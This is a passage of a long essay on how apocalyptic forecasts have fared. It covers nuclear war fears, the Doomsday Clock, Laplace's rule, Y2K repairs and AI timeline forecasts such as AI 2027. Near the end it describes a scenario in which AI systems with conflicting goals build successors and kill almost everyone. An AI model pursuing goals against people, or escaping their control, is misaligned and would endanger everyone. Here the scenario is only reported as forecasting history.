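| 1964 | Under 200 |
| 1967 | About 120 |
| 1972–78 | 71 on average |
| 1981 | 318 |
| 1983 | 665 |

Until 1963, polling companies regularly asked Americans whether they expected another world war. After that they rarely asked, and when they did, they found much less worry. The historian Spencer Weart called this the only well-documented case in which most of the world's citizens "suddenly stopped paying attention" to a continuing threat to their survival.

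The second wave was larger. In 1979 NATO decided to put several hundred new missiles in Europe unless the Soviet Union limited its own, and in 1981 Ronald Reagan became president and spoke openly about fighting a limited nuclear war. Huge numbers of Europeans demonstrated. American campaigners called on both superpowers to freeze their arsenals, and up to a million people rallied for a freeze in New York in June 1982. Voters in most states that held a referendum supported it, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983. That November 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. A year later students at Brown University voted to have the health service stock suicide pills for survivors.

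The Freeze lost momentum after Reagan's re-election in 1984 and merged with SANE in 1987. Concern lasted longer among the wider public, with between 20% and 37% of Americans still telling pollsters in the mid-1980s that nuclear war was the country's most important problem. By the early 1990s, that fear had almost disappeared.

### Why concern fell

Magazines had already lost interest in nuclear war when Snow's deadline passed at the end of 1970, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that missed predictions drove people away. The revival ten years later fits that explanation even less well, since much of the public took up the same fear again despite his mistake. Most of the warnings in this second wave gave no date.

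Russell's one-week prediction is the only one in the table that failed shortly before a collapse in concern. Yet magazines printed more than 400 articles on nuclear subjects in 1963, the year after the crisis. The press made fun of Russell in the autumn of 1962, but mainly for behaving like a head of government. Time joked that he was writing to world leaders so often that the British government could hardly get a word in, but it also credited his plea to Moscow with prompting Khrushchev's first reaction to the American blockade.

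Treaties fit the first decline much better. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A test ban had been one of the movement's chief aims. *Toward a Sane Nuclear Policy* (1960), a pamphlet addressed to that year's summit in Paris, had named it as one of the most important things the leaders could agree on. The treaty cut no arsenals, but it removed the fallout that had worried parents and put the explosions out of sight. The number of articles fell by more than half within a year, though this may be partly because magazines had finished covering the treaty.

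The second decline followed a different pattern. The Freeze had begun to fade three years before Washington and Moscow signed a treaty in December 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. The political scientist David Meyer argues in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians had by then co-opted the campaign by adopting its language and offering arms-control talks in place of a freeze. Such talks could reassure people even before there was a treaty. European campaigners had also lost their immediate objective when NATO began installing the missiles in late 1983.

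Competition from other issues better explains why the first movement stayed small than why it shrank. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer listed the Vietnam War and the test ban among several causes of the decline. But American combat troops arrived in Vietnam in March 1965, after the steepest fall in coverage. The war then occupied people who might otherwise have returned to nuclear disarmament. The civil rights movement could have drawn people away earlier, since its March on Washington took place in the same month the test ban was signed.

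Mueller thinks instead that fear rose and fell with political tension between the superpowers and had little to do with how many weapons they owned. This explanation fits both declines in concern. During the 1970s the two sides became far better able to destroy each other while the public worried less, and concern rose again when relations soured. It also helps to explain why nuclear campaigners had so little control over the size of their audience, which grew when leaders threatened each other and shrank when relations improved. However, tension is hard to measure separately from the fear it is supposed to explain.

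### A clock without a date

Manhattan Project scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the magazine introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board sets the hands each year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) cites three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers and the coming expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. It also cites climate change, artificial bacteria that might evade natural defences, and AI, so the Clock does not measure nuclear risk alone.

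The Doomsday Clock has no dates to miss because its minutes do not correspond to any period on a calendar. News organisations also disagree about what midnight means. The Daily Beast's *Doomsday Clock Inches Closer to Midnight Than Ever Before* (2026) describes it as a point of extreme danger, not a prediction of an actual apocalypse, while WRTV's *Doomsday clock now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) describes it as the point at which humans have made the Earth uninhabitable. Under the first definition, the Clock could reach midnight without a war following, while under the second, nobody would be left to check the setting.

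Critics therefore object that the Clock can never be wrong, and Mueller mocks it for having stood a few minutes from midnight since the 1940s. It cannot be right either, so the board earns no credit for good judgement. According to the Associated Press's *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026), the Clock stood at 17 minutes from midnight at the end of the Cold War. That is twelve times as far as today, but the board does not claim that the danger is now twelve times as great.

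The setting carries some information, since the board is at least claiming that the world is more dangerous than it was a year ago, and others can dispute that. But it responds badly to short crises. The Clock showed seven minutes throughout 1962 because the Cuban crisis began and ended between settings. If the board published a yearly probability for each danger beside the Clock, people could compare its judgement with other forecasters'.

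### What 81 quiet years show

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a record like this one. If something has happened in *s* of *n* years, its estimated chance of happening next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). There was no nuclear war in the 81 years from August 1945 to August 2026, so the rule gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year.

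The rule assumes that the yearly chance of war, *p*, never changes, and that before any evidence every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each year without a war multiplies the plausibility of a given *p* by (1 − p), so high values quickly become implausible. After 81 such years, the average value of *p*, weighted by plausibility, is 1/83. Adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without, gives the same result.

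The chance of at least one war in the next *k* years is k/(82 + k), which is 11% for ten years and 50% for 82 years.

Several of the choices behind the 1.2% are debatable:

| Choice | Chance of nuclear war next year |
|---|---|
| 81 quiet years since August 1945 | 1.2% |
| Start in 1949, when a second country had the bomb | 1.3% |
| Start in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up | 2.8% |
| Include 1945 as a year with a nuclear war | 2.4% |
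| Add half an imaginary year of each kind instead of a whole one | 0.6% |

The last change matters because the original assumption implies that a yearly chance above 50% is initially no less plausible than one below it, which few people believed even in 1945. With a record this short, changing the starting assumption can halve the estimate.

Laplace's rule also gives a rough standard for judging the old forecasts. At the end of 1960, the world had gone 15 years without an accidental nuclear explosion, so the rule gives a 38% chance of one in the following ten. Someone who knew only that record could reasonably have been quite alarmed, but had no grounds for Snow's certainty. In 2004, after 59 years without nuclear terrorism, the rule gives a 14% chance for the next decade, close to the 15% at which Allison thought his advice would still hold.

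Mueller argues that "either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated". This is a fair criticism of anyone who thought nuclear war was close to certain. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be about 1 in 5,000, and at 5% it would be under 2%. But at 1% a year the chance would be 44%, so avoiding war would not have taken unusual luck. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against the most alarming warnings but only modest evidence against a yearly risk of 1%.

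### Close calls

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald replied to Mueller that enough near misses had occurred to demonstrate the risk. One nearly fulfilled Snow's prediction within weeks, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina in January 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of the bombs went through most of the steps towards detonation, and a government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion.

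As in Hellman's breakdown of a war over Cuba, the yearly risk of nuclear war is the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that each one leads to war. *Time to extinction of civilization* (2019), a page on the volunteer-written site Wikiversity, counted two near misses, the Cuban crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. They were 21 years apart, and another 36 years had passed without a third, which suggests a rate of about one in 57 years, or 1.8% a year. The page assumed that each incident had a 45% chance of leading to war, which makes the yearly risk about 0.8%. Nobody has measured that chance, and if it were 5%, the yearly risk would be about 0.09%.

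Counting more near misses adds almost no information about the risk of nuclear war beyond the fact that none has happened. Suppose historians find ten near misses since 1945. Laplace's rule then gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of leading to war, and with ten incidents in 81 years, the yearly risk is about 1%. If they find twenty, incidents are twice as frequent but each looks about half as dangerous, and the yearly risk is 1.1%. To improve the estimate, historians have to find out how close each incident came to war, for instance whether several safeguards remained or only one switch.

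Estimates vary widely as a result. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* (2019), another Wikiversity page, collected estimates of the chance of nuclear war over 70 years, ranging from 0.007% to 99%. One, based on an answer from the forecasting company Good Judgment, was 40%, or about 0.7% a year.

The list of near misses is also incomplete, because governments hide them. The public learned only in 2002 that officers on a Soviet submarine may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

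### Records that only survivors can keep

Nobody would be left to look back on a war that killed everyone, so the historical record could not include one, however great the danger was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow".

Suppose the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone is either 0.1% or 2%, and both seemed equally likely in 1945. The chance of 81 years without such a war is 92% in the first case and 19% in the second, so under ordinary Bayesian updating, belief in the higher figure should fall from 50% to 17%. People who accept the "anthropic shadow" argument object that nobody could have observed anything except survival. On their view, survival isn't evidence for either figure, and belief should stay at 50%. Their opponents answer that people were less likely to be alive today if the danger was high, so being alive is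 evidence that it was low.

The dispute matters less if a nuclear war would leave many survivors. Suppose it would kill half of humanity. Ignoring later births and second wars, 33% of the people alive after 81 years would remember no nuclear war if the annual risk was 2%, and 96% would if it was 0.1%. Someone who accepts the objection should then lower the probability they give to the 2% risk to 25%, which is not far from the ordinary answer.

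So the bias mainly weakens the evidence against forecasts of extinction, such as the first of Russell's three possibilities. It doesn't apply to Snow's or Allison's forecasts, because billions of people would have survived to see a single bomb go off by accident or in a terrorist attack.

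## Telling an averted disaster from a false alarm: Y2K

Y2K offers a better test of prevention than the Cold War, because every country reached the year 2000 within about a day of the others and some had prepared far more than others. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without its safeguards to see whether they prevented a nuclear war.

### The fault and its date

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) writes that storing years as two digits was sensible in the 1960s, when data often sat on 80-column punched cards and computer storage was very expensive. Later programmers kept the habit, mainly because they did not expect their programs to last until 2000.

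A program that stores years as two digits can calculate age by subtracting the birth year from the current year. For a child born in 1995, this gave 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999, but 00 − 95 = −95 in 2000, which becomes 95 if the program ignores the minus sign. In January 2000, payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated such a child as a 95-year-old, so the parents did not receive a family subsidy.

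Engineers could repair a program by expanding every year to four digits, but they then had to change every other program and file that shared its data. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two-digit years and changed how the program interpreted them. For example, a program could read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999.

William Miller and the Paddocks calculated their dates, so they could have been right about the event but wrong about the timing. With Y2K, the calendar set the date. If two-digit years were going to break a program, they would do so when it first had to handle the year 2000, so people who had predicted failures could hardly claim afterwards that they were right but early.

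Programs that used future dates had to handle the year 2000 before it arrived. In December 1999, card machines in British shops rejected valid cards because the machines checked dates four working days ahead. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) reports that Gartner, a consultancy that had helped to raise the alarm, estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999 and only about 10% on 1 January 2000. Engineers could also test for failures early by setting clocks forward. In a 1997 test, Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out.

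### Four forecasters

Tests like Chrysler's confirmed the technical warning that unrepaired systems would make mistakes. Forecasts of social collapse or a long recession also assumed that engineers would miss the deadline on many important systems, that the remaining faults would stop essential services, and that those failures would spread faster than people could work around them. If each of these steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of collapse would be one in eight.

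The technical warning came mostly from Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer. He recalled in an oral history by Columbia Engineering that he noticed the fault in 1978 and told his boss, who said that somebody would fix it in the next 22 years. In 1993 he warned in the magazine *Computerworld* that the fault would cost billions of dollars. IT World Canada reports that he did not choose the article's headline, "Doomsday 2000". By March 1999 he had published "Doomsday Avoided", arguing that most companies were repairing their systems (Los Angeles Times' *Awareness Is Helping Cool the Y2K Fever* (1999)). He spent that New Year's Eve on a flight from Chicago to London to show that he thought flying was safe. People still mocked him afterwards, and Saint Aardvark wrote in *Peter de Jager*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, that de Jager took it hard.

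In March 1998 Ed Yourdon, a well-known software consultant, wrote that New York, Chicago and a dozen other cities would "resemble Beirut" in January 2000, and that the US government would fail, "Period." The computer scientist Peter Norvig, who quotes the passage, adds that Yourdon softened his position in October 1999. On the morning of 1 January, Yourdon wrote in *Jan 1, 2000 Assessment of the Y2K Situation* (2000) that it was too early to judge and that he had "no regrets or apologies" for his own precautions. By May he had admitted, "I was wrong about Y2K". *Y2K Worrywarts Look Back* (Glasner, 2000) reported that he still thought he had been right about the size of the problem, and wrong only about how much of the repair work people would finish. But his 1998 forecast had not been conditional on the repairs. He kept working as a consultant and expert witness, though MDWiki's *Edward Yourdon*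 suggests that he may have lost credibility with some in his profession.

Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, put the chance of a long global recession at 70%, then cut it to 45% in early 1999, partly because repairs had progressed. The world economy grew strongly in 2000, which counts against both figures, but much less against the second. Yardeni remained a prominent Wall Street forecaster.

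Gary North, a Christian writer on economics, spent several years predicting chaos and tragedy. In January 2000 he admitted he had been wrong, and he left his old essays online. He had less reputation to lose than Yourdon, since critics were already calling him a "Y2Krackpot" in the 1990s, according to eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K*.

Official forecasts were much milder by the end. In the foreword to a US Commerce Department report by Brown and Campbell (1999), the economist Robert Shapiro compared Y2K to a tangled shoelace for a world-class marathon runner.

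### What the work cost and what failed anyway

Nobody knows how much the world spent. Thomas gives a range of $300–500 billion but says the evidence for it is poor. Most of these estimates come from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000):

| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | About $100 billion | |
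| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | $300–600 billion, later $2 trillion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | | $500 billion |

Gartner raised its estimate of worldwide Y2K costs to include risk assessment and contingency plans. Some of the money went on new systems that organisations would soon have needed anyway.

The Senate committee knew of hundreds of failures by the end of February 2000, but none had caused serious disruption. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a 100-year film rental. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty repair. Thomas also lists 15 shutdowns of nuclear reactors, though some may have been coincidences. Yourdon noted on the day that two American plants had shut down and that early reports gave other causes.

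The most harmful failure on Thomas's list began in January 2000, when a computer system in nine British hospitals started getting pregnant women's dates of birth wrong. More than 150 women received incorrect results from tests for Down's syndrome, and women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

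### Comparing the prepared with the unprepared

If repairs averted a disaster, places that made few repairs should have suffered one. Comparing them with places that made many repairs is fair only if both groups relied on computers to a similar extent, one group's repairs did not also protect the other, and failures were equally visible in both.

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had argued in the press in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems, compared preparation with outcomes. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, Eastern European countries did almost nothing, and many of America's 23 million small businesses were not ready. None of them had serious trouble.

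Advice and plans from before 1 January 2000 show that people who urged repairs expected trouble in unprepared countries. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the date, and the American and Australian governments planned to evacuate embassy staff from some unprepared countries. The trouble did not occur, and the Senate committee admitted that it found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising".

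The difference in preparation is hard to measure. Thomas quotes an international estimate, which used telephone lines as a rough guide to the number of computers, that spending in 1999 was $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. These figures may understate the gap between the United States and Italy, because the International Data Corporation's figures put only about a quarter of American spending in 1999. If Italy spent little before then, the gap over the whole period was nearer eight to one than two to one, which would make comparing the two countries a stronger test of whether preparation mattered.

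Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. He thinks that, except in a few critical systems, most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only once they appear. He argues that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and if a third of all failures were due in 1999, a year without critical failures implied few or none to come. Thomas told Columbia Engineering that he too was fairly confident by late 1999, because failures had not been multiplying, though he still stored dried food and filled his baths with water.

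### Why the unprepared coped

Defenders of the repairs explain the calm in unprepared places in several ways. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compares the spending to fire insurance, and the article's full title calls companies that did no work "plain lucky". Luck can explain why one firm escaped, but millions of firms cannot all be lucky unless they shared some protection.

Another explanation is that some countries had fewer computers to fail. This works for very poor countries but not for Italy, where computers were widespread. Quiggin adds that, on the usual account, less advanced countries should have had more trouble because they relied more on old machines and programs.

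Shared repairs explain more. Rankin pointed out in *Rankin On Thursday* in January 2000 that fixing many problems in America also fixed them worldwide, and The Conversation makes the same point about software patches. Multinational companies also repaired their foreign plants and influenced preparations in the countries around them. Shared repairs probably protected most small firms, which bought their software, but they could not protect programs that a bank or ministry had written for itself. Quiggin asks why Australia should not have waited for other people's repairs, as Italy did. But if every country had waited, there would have been no repairs to share, so his question is about who should have paid for the repairs.

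Late repairs also explain a good deal, probably including much of Italy's escape. In 1996 repairing a line of code was expected to cost $1–2, rising to over $4 by 1998. Thomas reports that the price instead fell to a few cents because automated tools improved so much. Repairing a million lines would cost $1.5 million at $1.50 a line, but $30,000 at three cents. The Senate committee thought observers had underestimated how much work took place in the last two months of 1999. In *Reflection on Y2K*, Young found from surveys that late starters usually met the deadline. Because late repairs could cost so much less, spending is a poor measure of preparation. This weakens Quiggin's comparison, though the fall in price supports the complaint that early starters overpaid.

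Many organisations fixed faults as they appeared. Over 70% of companies in American surveys had Y2K glitches before 1 January 2000, and the public noticed almost none of them. When midnight reached Saipan, in the western Pacific, a screen at an Ace Hardware store showed the year 1900, and the company sent a correction to all its shops before the new year reached America.

Fixing on failure works if somebody notices the fault quickly and can undo the damage. The British hospitals did not notice theirs. At an aluminium plant on 31 December 1996, a control program subtracted the day of the year, 366, from 366, got zero where it needed a positive number, and shut everything down, which damaged equipment. That was a leap-year fault, but two-digit years could have similar effects. Waiting was probably right for most small firms but wrong for hospitals and heavy industry.

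Under-reporting is the weakest explanation for why Y2K appeared to cause so little disruption. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had found some there. The record is therefore missing many small failures, but no country could have hidden a national blackout or the collapse of its banks.

### What the repairs prevented

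Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, gives examples of serious faults that engineers found in time. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP said an error found on its oil platforms justified its whole programme. About 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the Ministry of Defence identified over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and that 35% needed fixing.

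These faults were real, but they would not necessarily have caused disasters. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear operator moved its computers' clocks forward to 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down, which is expensive but safe. To count such a case as an averted catastrophe, someone would have to show that the fault would have led to one.

Britain's tax authority came close to making that calculation. It spent £30 million on repairs, and the government estimated that a failure of its main systems could have cost up to ten times as much. By the C/L rule, a loss that large would justify the repairs if the chance of failure without them was above 10%, which is easy to believe for old programs full of dates.

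Forecasters exaggerated much more about embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery. Predictions of blackouts relied heavily on these chips because nobody could replace them all in time. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had cut the estimate by a factor of at least 2,000, to 0.001%. Most of that danger had never existed, so repairs could not have averted it.

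Many faults also remained in repaired software. Yourdon cited independent checks that found 100 to 1,000 Y2K errors per million lines of code already repaired and tested, 30–40% of them moderate to serious. Abbey National, a British bank, had 14 million lines to check. At those rates, it would have had 420 to 5,600 moderate or serious errors left unless it paid for a second check. If many organisations were in this position and still had little trouble in January 2000, most of the errors must have been easy to cope with.

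The repairs probably prevented many costly failures, mainly in large organisations with their own old programs, but society probably would not have collapsed even if much less work had been done. Nobody can say what share of the money was well spent.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' desire to avoid blame. A manager who proposed waiting for faults to appear before fixing them would get little credit if nothing went wrong and might be sued if something did, while one who approved every repair could always say that the repairs had worked. Some suppliers took advantage of this, and Thomas recalls that a few refused to certify equipment they knew had no clock.

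### Who got the credit

The official reviews credited the repairs. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary. In the US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), the American coordinator, John Koskinen, said the work had prevented massive disruption. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) said it had averted a crisis. These reviewers had run or promoted the effort. Quiggin complains that neither the Australian nor the American government weighed the effort's costs against its benefits.

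At first most of the American public agreed with the officials, but opinion later reversed:

| Poll | Took the danger seriously | Thought it exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 28 December 1999 | 59% called the warnings necessary precautions | 38% called them unnecessary overreactions |
| CBS News, 2 January 2000 | 63% credited the time and effort spent on repairs | 32% said the problems were not serious to begin with |
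| YouGov, January 2024 (ages 30 and over) | 14% said "a serious problem which was effectively managed" | 68% said "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources" |

Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* and CBS News' *Poll* show that public opinion barely changed in the week when nothing happened, so the lack of a disaster did not by itself discredit the warning. But people's early credit for the preparations may have had little to do with knowledge of computers, since 59% in the same CBS poll also credited government precautions for the absence of terrorism that weekend.

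The polls asked different questions, and YouGov combined exaggeration and waste in one answer, but the fall from 63% to 14% is probably too large for wording alone to explain. Opinion had begun to shift within months. Quiggin cites a survey from 2000 in which 63% of computer professionals and consumers thought Y2K was mostly hype. He also looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K. More than 100 treated it either as an example of unfounded fear or as the cause of a boom and slump in equipment sales.

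People who had predicted a quiet January got no more thanks than the people who made the repairs. Quiggin's later article *Y2K* describes the outcome for sceptics like himself as "vindication, but no credit".

By 2017, according to Thomas, people often cited Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings, including those about climate change. That shows the argument had become popular, but people who use it may have doubted climate scientists anyway. To establish harm, researchers would need evidence that beliefs about Y2K make people respond less to a new warning, and neither the polls nor the news stories provide it. The memory of Y2K could even help with similar faults. The Senate committee expected the publicity to leave engineers better prepared for 2038, when the clocks in some Unix computer systems will run out.

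Governments kept some benefits from their Y2K work. British departments had lists of their computer systems and up-to-date plans for continuing work during a breakdown, and one customs region cut its local administrative systems by almost 60%. American officials had new contacts in the industries that run power, telephones and banking. Governments kept less of the international coordination, as the centre that had coordinated national efforts was due to close on 1 March 2000.

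### Keeping the evidence

When a warning leads people to fix a problem, the fix tends to remove the evidence that the warning was needed. An engineer can show a sceptic a program failing before it is repaired, but afterwards it works just as it would if it had never had a fault. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, called the Y2K repairs "invisible work". As the earlier arithmetic on precautions showed, nobody can tell how much the precautions did just from the date passing quietly, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

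Engineers can collect much of the evidence before the date. They can move the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of each system and record what fails, how soon anyone would notice, and what the failure would cost. The Ministry of Defence's count of vulnerable systems is part of such a record. A list of faults without their consequences is less useful, because a sceptic can fairly reply that most faults are trivial.

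A record of what happens to the unprepared is even more valuable if somebody predicted it in advance. In October 1999, surveys rated 86% of Britain's small and medium-sized firms as on course or finished with their Y2K preparations. If that held for the 250,000 firms with 10 to 249 employees, about 35,000 were neither. Researchers could have recorded how many of those firms they expected to fail, and how badly, then surveyed them in January alongside a matched group of prepared firms. They would also have needed to ask which firms had received patches from their suppliers. The study would have cost very little compared with the repairs, and it would have tested whether the warning was right while people still remembered why they had believed it.

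## AI forecasts that moved: AI 2027 and its revisions

The engineers who warned about Y2K knew when failures would come and argued about how bad they would be, but people who warn about AI also have to estimate the date. Since 2025, the best-known of these forecasters have moved their dates several years later and then several years earlier. Many older AI forecasts missed their dates, but the year these forecasters are famous for, 2027, has not begun as of December 2026, so *AI 2027* is a case of revised forecasts and not of a missed date.

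### The first decades

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists their forecast first. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

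Simon's forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years came true in 1997, after 39 years, so "right, but early" describes it fairly. That description doesn't fit his second forecast, which no machine had fulfilled decades after its deadline.

These dates were promises more than warnings, and research funders lost patience before most of the dates arrived. In 1973, when only the chess date had passed, the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of what its researchers had promised, and British support for the field shrank.

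A website that collects only failed predictions can't show what the whole field expected. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, their median estimate was that human-level machine intelligence was about 50 years away.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to study the record more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 statements about AI's future, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. People still cite the paper as evidence that AI is always twenty years away.

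The finding about experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to separate experts from non-experts actually recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it. When AI Impacts sorted the same people by occupation, those working specifically on AGI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did.

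The similarity to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction made in 1980 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a year within the next 32 years. The predictions that had failed were therefore bound to be those with short horizons, and a new twenty-year forecast would resemble them whether or not it was right.

### Dated warnings that have expired

Few early forecasters were trying to frighten anyone. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not be built before the end of the century, but he thought humanity's survival depended on building one soon. Minsky came closer to a warning in 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that once computers got control, "we might never get it back". The same article quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to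 eight years", though he later disputed that quotation.

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, told a NASA symposium that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He named physical extinction as one possible outcome. In November 2014 Elon Musk wrote in a comment on the website Edge that the risk of something "seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe. 10 years at most." He added that he was not crying wolf, and the comment soon disappeared.

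Both deadlines have passed without the human era ending, but neither warning is easy to judge. Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. An admirer could say that the "technological means" existed by then and only needed scaling up, while a critic could say that no generally superhuman AI was in sight. Musk did not say what would count as seriously dangerous. He also predicted a risk rather than an event, and a risk can be real for ten years without anything happening.

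### What *AI 2027* predicted

AI 2027 is much easier to check because Kokotajlo and colleagues included many figures and specific months. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the work of building better AI. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it has two endings.

| Milestone | Meaning | When it comes in the story |
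|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job on AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the whole job of the best AI researcher | September 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Far surpasses the best humans at every kind of thinking | Around the end of 2027 |
| Catastrophe | AI kills almost everyone | 2030, in one of the two endings |

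The first two definitions come from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story. A superhuman AI researcher is an expert in one occupation. It might be no better than today's systems at running a factory or treating patients, though the forecasters expect it to build successors that are. A catastrophe also requires that those successors have goals that conflict with people's and that nobody stops them. Even in the story, disaster comes after 2027, and only in the less hopeful ending.

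The forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025, weeks after AI 2027 was published, that he had read it, but many readers saw only the date. By January 2026 newspapers were reporting later forecasts under headlines such as the Guardian's "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". AI Futures Project complained that some papers confused modes with medians and presented Lifland's figures as Kokotajlo's. The headlines also treated forecasts of what AI would be able to do as a date for the end of humanity.

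### The revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published the longest series of forecasts. Their medians since the start of 2025 are below. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They now call this top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
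|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 (given in December 2024) |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | No new figure |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | No new figure | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | No new figure |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
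| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Slightly earlier than before |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April 2026 figures for AGI are approximate because AI Futures Project said only that they had moved earlier by about a year and a half. In November the forecasters gave probabilities that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, ranging from 35% to 65%, instead of medians.

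Kokotajlo and Lifland both brought their AGI forecasts forward by decades before they moved them back by a few years. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by late 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2050 a year later. Starting the record at the beginning of 2025 leaves out these earlier changes and makes the first half of the table look like a doomsday prophecy being postponed.

Waiting alone can't explain the postponements. In the earlier log-normal example, more than three quiet years moved the median by only about a year and a half, but Kokotajlo's median moved by more than three years during 2025. He and Lifland gave other reasons. In February 2025 Kokotajlo accepted an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between scoring well on benchmarks (standard tests for AI) and doing the real job. In July Lifland corrected errors in their published model and took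 account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

In August Kokotajlo pushed back his AGI date again after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) looked at the length of programming task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI could complete half the time. That length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, against 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. The forecasters moved their dates later even though progress had sped up, because Greenblatt had thought it might speed up much more.

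### Grading their own story

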